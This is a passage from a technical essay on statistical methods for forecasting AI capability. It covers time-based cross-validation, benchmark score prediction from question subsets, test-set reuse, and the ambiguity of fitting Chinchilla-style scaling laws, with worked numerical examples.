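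For a forecast, the natural split is by time. The analyst fits the model to systems released before a cut-off date and tests it on later ones. Suppose a developer releases one system a month for a year, and the systems score 10, 13, 14, 15, 19, 20, 21, 25, 26, 27, 31 and 32 points. An analyst compares a straight line fitted by least squares with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts each score as the average for the two training systems closest in date. The analyst tests both models on a random split that holds out months 3, 6, 8 and 11, and on a split by time that holds out months 9 to 12.

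| Average error, in points | Random split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| Straight line | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The two models do equally well on the random split. Every held-out month has a training month on either side, so averaging the neighbours works well. In the split by time, the closest training systems are always those of months 7 and 8, so the nearest-neighbour model predicts 23 points for all four later systems, which score between 26 and 32. The line does well because the trend continued for four more months, but the test cannot show whether it will continue for another year.

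The result from a single cut-off may depend on the date chosen. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested several ways of predicting newer models' abilities and found that the error of each varied substantially between periods. The usual remedy is to move the cut-off forward repeatedly and average the errors. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) also describes a blocked version of k-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each block of time in turn. For most blocks, this version trains the model on later data as well as earlier data, so it does not imitate forecasting.

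A split by time leaks information when the training data contain something that nobody knew at the cut-off. For example, if an analyst calculates every system's capability score in one joint fit, the results of later systems influence the scores of earlier ones. The analyst's own knowledge of later events can also leak into the fit. Someone who knows that progress sped up after the cut-off may choose an equation that can bend upwards, and no way of dividing the data prevents that.

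Finally, the analyst can hold out the largest or strongest systems, as some researchers do when they test scaling laws on their biggest training runs. This split tests whether a relationship holds beyond the range of the fit. Information about the held-out systems leaks into the fit if the analyst uses them to set the amount of regularisation, or if the fit includes smaller models trained on their answers. The test is too easy if the gap between the training and test systems is smaller than the gap in the intended use. For example, a fitted model that predicts well at twice the training range may still fail at a hundred times that range.

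### Leave-one-out predictive density

With as many folds as observations, each fold contains a single observation, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Bayesian statisticians often combine it with the logarithmic score. The result is the expected log predictive density, or ELPD-LOO:

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ)

For each observation yᵢ, the analyst finds the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to it when fitted to all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these values, and higher scores are better.

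Suppose a system passes 7 of 8 attempts at a task, and the analyst's model starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s passes in m attempts, this model gives the next attempt a probability of (s + 1)/(m + 2) of passing. Leaving out one of the passes leaves 6 passes in 7 attempts, so the model gives the missing pass a probability of 7/9. Leaving out the failure leaves 7 passes in 7 attempts, so the model gives the failure a probability of only 1/9. The ELPD-LOO is 7 ln(7/9) + ln(1/9), or −3.96. If the model were fitted to all eight attempts and then scored on the same eight, the score would be −3.17. The difference of 0.79 is the penalty for estimating one coefficient, close to the 1 that AIC would deduct on this scale. A model that fixes the success rate at 50% scores −5.55, so estimating the rate is worthwhile here.

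Refitting a large model once for every observation can take too long. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, avoid the refits with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. A Bayesian fit usually produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. To imitate the removal of an observation, the method gives less weight to the sets that predicted that observation well. A few sets may then get very large weights, so the method smooths the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023), the result for an observation is unreliable if the distribution's shape parameter exceeds 0.7, which happens with highly influential observations.

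ELPD-LOO has the same weakness as the random split when the aim is to forecast. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, call it overly optimistic because later observations help to predict earlier ones. Their alternative uses the same logarithmic score but bases each prediction only on earlier observations.

### Choosing the equation on the same data

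Analysts often use cross-validation to choose a functional form and then report the chosen form's cross-validated error as its expected error on new data. That figure is too low. Suppose 20 equations all have a true error of 1.00, and cross-validation estimates each error independently with a standard error of 0.10. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average 0.81. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because the estimates come from the same data and tend to be too high or too low together.

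Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the test:

1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an ordinary cross-validation of all the candidate equations and pick the winner.
3. Fit the winner to all the remaining data and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Different rounds may select different equations, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting, not one equation. If the selected equation changes often, the data do not clearly favour any functional form. With 14 AI systems and five folds at both levels, each inner fit uses only about nine systems, so frequent changes are likely.

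Nesting matters more for the reported error than for the choice of algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Selecting with ordinary cross-validation generally gave an algorithm about as good as selecting with nested cross-validation, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), nesting cannot fix unrepresentative data, wrong labels, or an outer split that separates related observations. It also cannot correct for equations that the analyst tried and dropped before setting up the procedure.

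### Predicting a full benchmark from a few questions

Running a powerful AI system on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict its score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part. Tests of these predictions show how much the choice of split can matter. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. The methods could learn from "source" models' answers to every question, and then estimated the full score of each "target" model from its answers to 50 questions.

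The simplest method takes 50 questions at random and reports the average. Zhang and colleagues added a baseline that also picks 50 questions at random but uses the source models to fit a ridge regression from the answers to the full score. They tested every method 100 times on each of two splits. The first split used a random 75% of the models as sources and the rest as targets, while the second used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

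| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The same, with the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response model with clustering (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected sample average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On models similar to those used for the fit, regression on a random sample of questions beat most of the methods that select questions carefully. On stronger models, its error was about three times that of a plain average. Increasing the sample to 200 questions reduced the plain average's error on stronger models to 2.0 points, but the regression's error was still 11.1 points.

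A simplified calculation shows how such a large error can arise. Suppose the source models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points. For a model similar to the sources, the best prediction is only two-thirds of the way from 50% to its sample score, because an unusually high sample score is probably partly luck. If a much stronger model has a true score of 80%, the same rule predicts 70% on average. This shrinkage towards the source average reduces error for models similar to the sources but causes most of the error for the stronger one.

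The corrected average avoids this problem by using the source models only to judge whether the sample was easy or hard. Its full name is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). For each target model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question. The estimate is then

sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sampled questions)

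where n is the number of questions in the sample and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70% on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the regression predicts 72% for those questions and 66% for the others. The sample was probably easy, so the estimate falls to 70 − 0.95 × 6, or 64.3%. If the regression has learned nothing and predicts the same value for every question, the correction is zero and the plain average remains. The method beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though with 200 questions its advantage almost disappeared.

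Zhang and colleagues also state that no method beats a plain average of twice as many questions, even for similar models. In their averaged results, this is true for stronger models but not for similar ones. For similar models, the best regression on 50 questions had an error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100. For stronger models, even the corrected average of 50 questions had an error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for a plain average of 100.

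*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) confirmed the main result with a better predictor. Its method chooses questions that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate one another, then fits a regression that also takes account of pairs of answers. With 30 source models and 10% of the questions, the average error on a random split was about 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a plain random sample of questions. The error was still 1.5 when they held out a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama models. When they trained on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%, it rose to 10.5, while the plain sample's error was 3.1. An analyst who ran only the first two tests would have had good reason to trust the method but would have been badly wrong about stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues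 recommend the method for models similar to the source models, such as successive versions of a model during training.

In November 2026, Ling and colleagues tested several methods on new model families, stronger models and later models. In every test, the methods that learn from past results did worse than a plain random sample. They conclude that fitting past records can hurt when the models change. But their main experiments gave the methods only five source models to learn from, and several of the methods did no better than random sampling even when the models did not change. Too little training data may therefore explain much of the result.

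The comparison shows why every such test should include a random sample. *Zipbench* (2026) reported that its method had an error of 3.2 points when predicting stronger models from weaker ones, lower than the errors of five alternatives. Those alternatives did not include random sampling. When Ling and colleagues included random sampling in a similar test, it had an error of 2.0 points and the Zipbench method had an error of 2.4.

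Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, draws 128 random samples of questions and keeps the one where five trial models' average scores are closest to their averages on a larger pool. It then reports a new model's plain average on that sample. Past results influence which questions the new model answers, but no fitted equation shrinks its score. For later models, this reduced the error from 2.0 points to 1.7.

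Other researchers predict a model's overall score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They tested their method on 27 of the models. For each one, they trained the method only on models released earlier and revealed some of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

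This is a real split by time, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the 27 models before looking at the errors. However, they count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of the 25 errors are zero, so the median is the third-smallest of the errors on the 15 scores that were actually predicted. Part of the improvement from one to ten revealed scores therefore comes from counting these zeros, and the typical error on a benchmark that nobody has run is larger than 2.6 points.

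### How a test set wears out

A held-out test stays independent only as long as its results do not influence the models it tests. Each time a developer changes something in response to a test score, a little information about the test set enters the next version. After enough rounds, the developer has in effect fitted the model to the test set, even without training on any of its questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports only a total score. A developer submits 100 lists of random answers. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 lists. The vote will score about 60% on the benchmark, more than six standard errors above chance, but it will score about 50% on new questions. Few developers would do this on purpose, but keeping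 the changes that raise a score and dropping the rest can fit luck in a similar way.

The simplest protection is to use the test set once. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use it many times in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst has full access to the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each query requests the average of any quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates it on both datasets. If the two results differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added. After a fixed number of these held-out answers, it stops responding.

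In the example of random answers, each list would score about 50% on both the training questions and the held-out ones. Thresholdout would nearly always return the training score, so the developer could not find out which lists had scored well by chance on the held-out questions. An analyst learns something new about the held-out data mainly when a model has overfitted the training data, and each such response uses up some of the budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the noise keeps Thresholdout's responses from depending much on any single held-out observation.

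The method adds noise that makes its answers less precise, so it suits large test sets better than a suite of 228 tasks. It also requires training data from the same source as the test data. Someone must keep the test data secret and count the queries, which is impossible for a public benchmark that developers can run on their own computers as often as they like.

### Forecasts registered before the outcome

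A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing a prediction before the outcome exists. The outcome then cannot leak into the fit, and the forecaster cannot adjust the equation after seeing it. Even a careful split of past data by time does not guarantee this, because the forecaster usually knows roughly what happened after the cut-off.

To be testable, a registered forecast must specify the measure and its version, the date, the systems that count, and how to score the error. A probability distribution is more useful than a single number because a proper scoring rule can then penalise overconfidence. Readers also need a list of all the registered forecasts, since the most accurate of 50 forecasters was probably partly lucky.

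The main weakness is that few outcomes arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives five 90% intervals using an overconfident method whose intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time. There is still a 34% chance that at least four of the five will contain the outcome, which would look like good calibration. Forecasting more quantities helps less than it seems to, because an unexpected speed-up in AI progress would affect many of them at once. If the errors of ten forecasts correlate at 0.5, they provide roughly as much information about a general tendency to forecast too high or too low as two independent forecasts would.

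A forecast for two years ahead takes two years to test, and by then the forecaster may have replaced the model that produced it. Backtests that split the data by time give weaker evidence but give it immediately, so it makes sense to discard bad models with backtests first and then register forecasts from the rest.

The measure used to score a forecast may also change before the outcome is known. About two months after Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon, METR corrected its fitting program, which lowered some recent horizons by enough to turn 24 hours into about 19. METR also considers its estimates unreliable in the range of the forecast, so the outcome is hard to judge. A forecaster can prepare for such changes by registering a fallback, such as a score on a fixed set of tasks that someone has agreed to keep running. But a fixed set eventually becomes too easy, and developers may train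 their systems on it in the meantime.

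## Scaling laws with equal fit and different forecasts

Scaling laws are well suited to strict tests of extrapolation. A developer trains many small language models, fits an equation to their results and uses it to predict the results of a model that may cost hundreds of times as much to train. An analyst can test the equation by leaving the largest runs out of the fit, or by registering a forecast before the large model finishes training. But two sets of coefficients can fit the small models equally well and still give very different predictions for the large one.

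### The equation and its coefficients

The outcome is usually a model's loss on text, which is the average logarithmic penalty for the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The most common equation for it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The analyst fits five coefficients: E, A, B, α and β.

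In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated coefficients that predict a loss of 1.974 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. That loss is the sum of a constant 1.8172, a parameter term of 0.0815 and a data term of 0.0752. Doubling the parameters would cut the parameter term by 21% but the total loss by less than 1%.

The division into three parts comes from theory, which splits a model's error into a part that no model can avoid, a part due to limited size and a part due to limited data (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025, *(Mis)Fitting*). The power-law shape of the last two terms is supported mainly by its match with experiments. Adding the terms assumes that size and data do not interact, meaning that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

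Developers use the equation to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6ND FLOPs (elementary arithmetic operations). For a budget of C FLOPs, the equation implies that the best model size is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and size and data should grow at the same rate.

In the standard fitting procedure, the residual z is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. Each residual incurs a Huber penalty:

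- z²/2 if z is between −0.001 and 0.001
- 0.001 × (|z| − 0.0005) otherwise

A log residual of 0.001 is a miss of about 0.1%. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly with the size of the miss rather than with its square, so a run that the equation misses by 10% counts about ten times as much as one it misses by 1%, instead of a hundred times.

Analysts fit the coefficients with a local optimiser, usually L-BFGS, because no formula gives the best values directly. The optimiser starts from one set of coefficients and changes them step by step to reduce the average penalty, or fitting error, until no small change helps. Better solutions may exist elsewhere, so analysts start it from every point on a grid and keep the best result. The original grid had 4,500 points. However fine the grid, analysts can't tell from this procedure how far the result is from the lowest possible fitting error.

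### The Chinchilla fit and its replication

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow equally fast. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed larger models.

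The procedure above was the third of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. It estimated a at 0.454, with a reported interval from 0.454 to 0.455. To check this estimate, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data for 245 models from a published figure. They read each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the equation without five outliers that had very little training text for their size.

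| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refit implies an 80% interval for a that is about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the published one. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The published precision would therefore have required about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

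One of their lead authors later explained that their program had averaged the penalties instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early. It also stopped early during the bootstrap, so the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values and every refit gave nearly the same answer. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data more precisely and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around a central estimate near 0.50. The very narrow interval reappeared with the common shortcut of starting each bootstrap refit from the original solution.

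The original coefficients imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, and their other two methods supported that figure. The refit also gives about 20. By the refitted equation, a developer who used 70 at Chinchilla's scale would need about 17% more computing power to reach the same loss. The increase is modest for a 3.5-fold error because the loss changes little near the optimum.

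The recommendation has been more robust than the coefficients. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed from a standard formula by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. When they deliberately subtracted or added up to about 40 million parameters for every model, α varied from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio no longer stayed constant as the compute budget grew.

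An error of this kind helps explain the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who had left out embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song simulated results from the Chinchilla equation, counted parameters as Kaplan had and kept to Kaplan's range of model sizes. The best model size then grew with an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. The same underlying curve can therefore produce both power laws, depending on the range of model sizes and which parameters the analyst counts.

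### Choices that change the result

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which fitted a scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied the analysis code, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or computing power. Most papers that gave their number of observations had fewer than 50, and one had four. Most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law.

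To test how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted the equation to the recovered Chinchilla data, another published dataset and models of their own. On the Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients produced nearly the same coefficients, although using the full grid of starting points led to a solution with a lower fitting error. On their own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's. Changing the measure of error mattered less than many other choices but still produced a wide range of recommended model sizes. Several optimisers gave similar results, and the rest differed with no obvious pattern.

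The choice of training runs also affected the fitted optimum. When Li and colleagues kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it was above 22. An analyst whose runs all fall on one side of the true optimum may therefore find an apparent optimum on that side.

Keeping the ratio of data to model size constant is worse, as in the earlier example of a developer who always doubles both together. If D is always 20N and α equals β, the two terms merge into (A + B/20^α)/N^α, and any A and B with the same sum in the brackets fit equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 900 fits of Kaplan's equation. In 183 of them, the optimiser changed only the exponents and left two of the four coefficients practically at their starting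 values, so a published coefficient may be little more than an initial guess.

Li and colleagues often judge a fit by how close it is to the published Chinchilla law, which is a poor standard because that law has errors. Their results are good evidence that the choices matter, but they do not show which choices are best.

### Nearly equal fits that disagree

Better optimisation does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found that solutions with nearly the same fitting error often make different forecasts. They call this the Rashomon effect, after the statistician Breiman's term for very different models that fit the same data about equally well.

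They first invented ten training runs, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and 2% noise, and fitted the simpler equation L = E + A/C^α. Two solutions had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training budget, the two solutions' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The underlying curve falls with an exponent of 0.47 at small budgets and 0.33 at large ones, but the fitted equation has a single exponent. Both solutions miss the data by about 6% on average, far more than 2% noise would cause, so an analyst who plotted the residuals would probably have seen that the functional form was wrong.

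Mlodozeniec and Frei then analyzed four real datasets with between 81 and 149 runs each, including the Chinchilla data and runs for Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the five-coefficient equation by the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points, then searched for other solutions that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest budget. Depending on the dataset, the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between these two forecasts. The search was local, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

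Part of this range comes from poor optimisation. The standard solutions had fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, and the worse a solution is, the more alternatives fit at least as well. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 100 runs, a solution 2% above the minimum would raise −2 ln L (where L is the likelihood, as in AIC) by about 2, too little to rule out the solution. A solution 180% above the minimum would raise it by about 103, enough to rule out the solution decisively. The Huber penalty would change these numbers, but a gap of 180% would still be far too large for noise to explain. Finer grids usually narrowed the ranges, though not always. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points found a better solution than the grid of 3,125.

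The differences also look larger in computing power than in loss. By the refitted equation, lowering the loss by 1% at Chinchilla's scale takes 2.1 times as much computing power. A 14-fold difference in computing power corresponds to a 3% difference in loss, and a 146-fold difference to about 5%. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to show whether a training run is going wrong but too inaccurate to compare how much computing power two training methods need.

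### How branch and bound works

To find out how good a solution is, Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a search that rules out whole regions of coefficients at once. They first rewrite each term A/x^α as K r^s. Here K is the term's value at the smallest x in the data, r is e^(−α), and s is ln(x/x_min), which is never negative. Raising E, K or r can then only raise the prediction for a training run or leave it unchanged. The search proceeds as follows:

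1. Take a box of coefficients, with a lower and an upper limit for each one.
2. For every training run, calculate the prediction with all the coefficients at their lower limits and again with all of them at their upper limits. Every other prediction from the box lies between the two.
3. If the observed loss lies outside that range, treat its distance from the range as an error that no solution in the box can avoid. The average penalty for these errors is a lower bound on the box's fitting error.
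4. Discard the box if this bound exceeds the fitting error of the best solution found so far. Otherwise cut the box in half along its widest side and repeat.

For example, a box for a one-input equation might have E between 1.5 and 1.6, K between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.70 and 0.75. For a run with s = 2, the predictions range from 1.99 (1.5 + 1.0 × 0.49) to 2.275 (1.6 + 1.2 × 0.5625). If the observed loss is 2.4, every solution in the box misses it by at least 5%.

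The search ends when no remaining box could improve on the best solution by more than a chosen tolerance. A second version finds an upper bound on the forecasts. It processes the boxes with the highest possible forecasts first, discards those that cannot contain a nearly optimal solution, and stops when the remaining box with the highest possible forecast contains only solutions within a slightly looser tolerance. The same procedure, starting with the lowest possible forecasts, finds the lower bound. No solution within the original tolerance can make a forecast outside these bounds.

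This guarantee applies only to the chosen equation and to coefficients within limits that the analyst sets in advance. It also assumes that the recorded losses are exact, although repeating a run with another random seed would give a slightly different loss. The bounds are therefore not a confidence interval, and the true loss may lie outside them. In the artificial example, every nearly optimal solution overestimates the loss for a budget of 3 × 10^23 FLOPs because the equation is wrong. The bounds are 0.12 and 0.24, but the curve that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045.

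Computing power is another limit. With three coefficients, each bound took less than a minute to compute, but tight bounds for five coefficients needed more computing power than Mlodozeniec and Frei had. The figures of 2% to 180% come with a guarantee that the factors of 14 to 146 lack.

### Successful extrapolations

The best evidence against these doubts is an accurate forecast by Marin, an open project that develops language models. Marin registered a prediction of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi suite, a 25-billion-parameter model that took 10^23 FLOPs to train. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models, the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less computing power than the training run. An error of 0.2% in the loss corresponds to an error of about 15% in computing power under the refitted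 Chinchilla equation at Chinchilla's scale.

Delphi's smaller runs are also one of the four datasets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different forecasts. The two results are compatible, since a forecaster can choose a good solution even when others fit equally well. Marin also had an easier task than someone who fits all possible combinations of size and data, because its training recipe specifies the model for each budget and the forecast only had to cover those models. One successful run is too few to distinguish good judgement from luck. The range of the small runs also matters. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a set of interactive charts for a later stage of training, predictions for large runs get worse when the user removes the largest of the small ones.

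A better functional form can also improve extrapolation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one coefficient to the Chinchilla equation:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the original equation. With any other value, the benefit of more data depends on the model's size, as in Kaplan's equation. Videau and colleagues compared the two versions on their own runs, called SK-Grid, and on a published dataset called Farseer. They tested each version on held-out runs within the fitted range and on runs with more parameters and data than any used in the fit.

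| Data | Equation | R-squared within range | Average error within range | Average error far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid | k = 1 | 0.992 | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| SK-Grid | k fitted | 0.998 | 0.33% | 0.70% |
| Farseer | k = 1 | 0.995 | 0.77% | 2.46% |
| Farseer | k fitted | 0.998 | 0.41% | 2.31% |

On SK-Grid, two equations with almost the same R-squared differ more than sevenfold in their error far outside the fitted range. On Farseer, the extra coefficient hardly helps that far outside the range. These tests include only three runs for SK-Grid and seven for Farseer, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Videau and colleagues also report that the two equations' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters diverge as budgets grow, differing about a hundredfold at the largest scales.

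All these forecasts keep the training method fixed, so they do not explain how loss has fallen over time as developers changed their methods.

### Predicting performance on tasks

Most users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. A downstream scaling law predicts a model's score on a task, often with the equation y = a × exp(cx) + b, where y is the score and x is the model's loss on a chosen sample of text.

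Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported scaling laws for them. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, varied erratically or jumped suddenly.

The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a question-answering task, to compare models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. At equal loss, RedPajama looked better if they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better if they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks shared by two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had more answer choices.

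The 39% figure applies to one set of tasks and models and is not a general success rate. Some irregularity also comes from study design. In one of the two studies, scores on the BoolQ task showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement and estimation methods may overcome the difficulties they found.

Marin's approach addresses one of these difficulties, which is that accuracy can stay flat while a model improves. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the right answer may rise from 10% to 20%, but it still answers incorrectly if a wrong answer keeps 40%. In the Delphi suite, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs even as these probabilities improve smoothly. Marin therefore first predicts the probabilities from computing power, then converts them into accuracy with an S-shaped curve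 fitted to other models. Marin has used this method to forecast three benchmarks, but the error of 0.2% applies to the loss, not to those forecasts. The second step also works only if the relationship between probability and accuracy is the same for the new model as for the models used to fit the curve.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues model accuracy directly, without using the loss. They report that a simple power law in computing power accurately describes the logarithm of accuracy if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This challenges the view that performance on tasks is inherently unpredictable. It does not contradict the finding that trends can change with the experimental set-up, since fixing the ratio removes one source of variation.

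Another option is to predict the best attainable score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits an S-shaped upper boundary to the benchmark scores of thousands of models, then tests whether boundaries fitted to earlier generations hold for later ones. The boundaries were mostly stable, except in mathematical reasoning, where they kept rising.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

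An exponent derived from the training text would not depend on which of several equally good solutions an optimiser happened to find. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive one for models limited only by the amount of text. They start from two properties of language:

- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit in proportion to n^(−γ).
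- The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens in proportion to n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text, not Chinchilla's exponent.)

In a text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation at that distance exceeds this noise. The real correlation falls as n^(−β), and setting this equal to P^(−1/2) shows that the longest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The excess loss falls as this distance to the power −γ, and therefore as P^(−γ/(2β)).

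Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, a hundred times as much text would extend the useful distance tenfold, which would cut the excess loss by a little more than half with the TinyStories value of γ. The exponents they derived closely matched the learning curves of two types of model trained on each dataset.

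Cagnetta and colleagues fit no coefficient to the learning curves, but they estimate γ from the losses of the model trained on the most text, because counting long sequences of words directly is impractical. The prediction therefore depends on trained models more than the phrase "no free parameters" suggests. The derivation also assumes that a model learns to use nearby tokens quickly enough for distance to be the main limit, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

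If these assumptions hold at larger scales, the exponent should stay the same, but it should change if correlations in the text weaken differently at long distances. So far the agreement covers only small datasets, and no one has tested it with an extrapolation comparable to Marin's 300-fold one. The derivation also does not determine E or the size term. In the refitted Chinchilla equation, E accounts for 92% of the predicted loss at Chinchilla's scale, so a forecaster would still have to fit the largest term.

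### Equations found by machine search

A computer can also search for the functional form itself. Researchers have begun testing AI systems on this task, for example with the benchmark *SLDBench v2* (2026). *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* borrows the idea of a shared equation across training settings from earlier work of this kind.

A search that selects equations only for close fit can easily choose one that extrapolates badly. Suppose four training runs each have ten times the budget of the one before, and their losses are exactly 1.8 + 1.2 × 10^(−0.15c), where c is 0, 1, 2 and 3. A quadratic curve for the logarithm of the loss matches all four losses to within 0.06%. But at 300 times the largest budget, it predicts a loss 3.5% too high, and beyond about 415 times, it predicts that more computing power raises the loss. With even a little noise in the losses, a search program could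 not tell the two equations apart by their fit.

A rule that loss must never rise with computing power would exclude this quadratic at large budgets, but many other wrong equations would pass. Scoring each candidate on larger held-out runs is a better filter, though the final test must then use even larger runs. That requirement also applies to equations invented by hand, such as that of Videau and colleagues, who added k after studying how the Chinchilla equation failed on the Farseer data.

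## Fitting a single scale of AI capability

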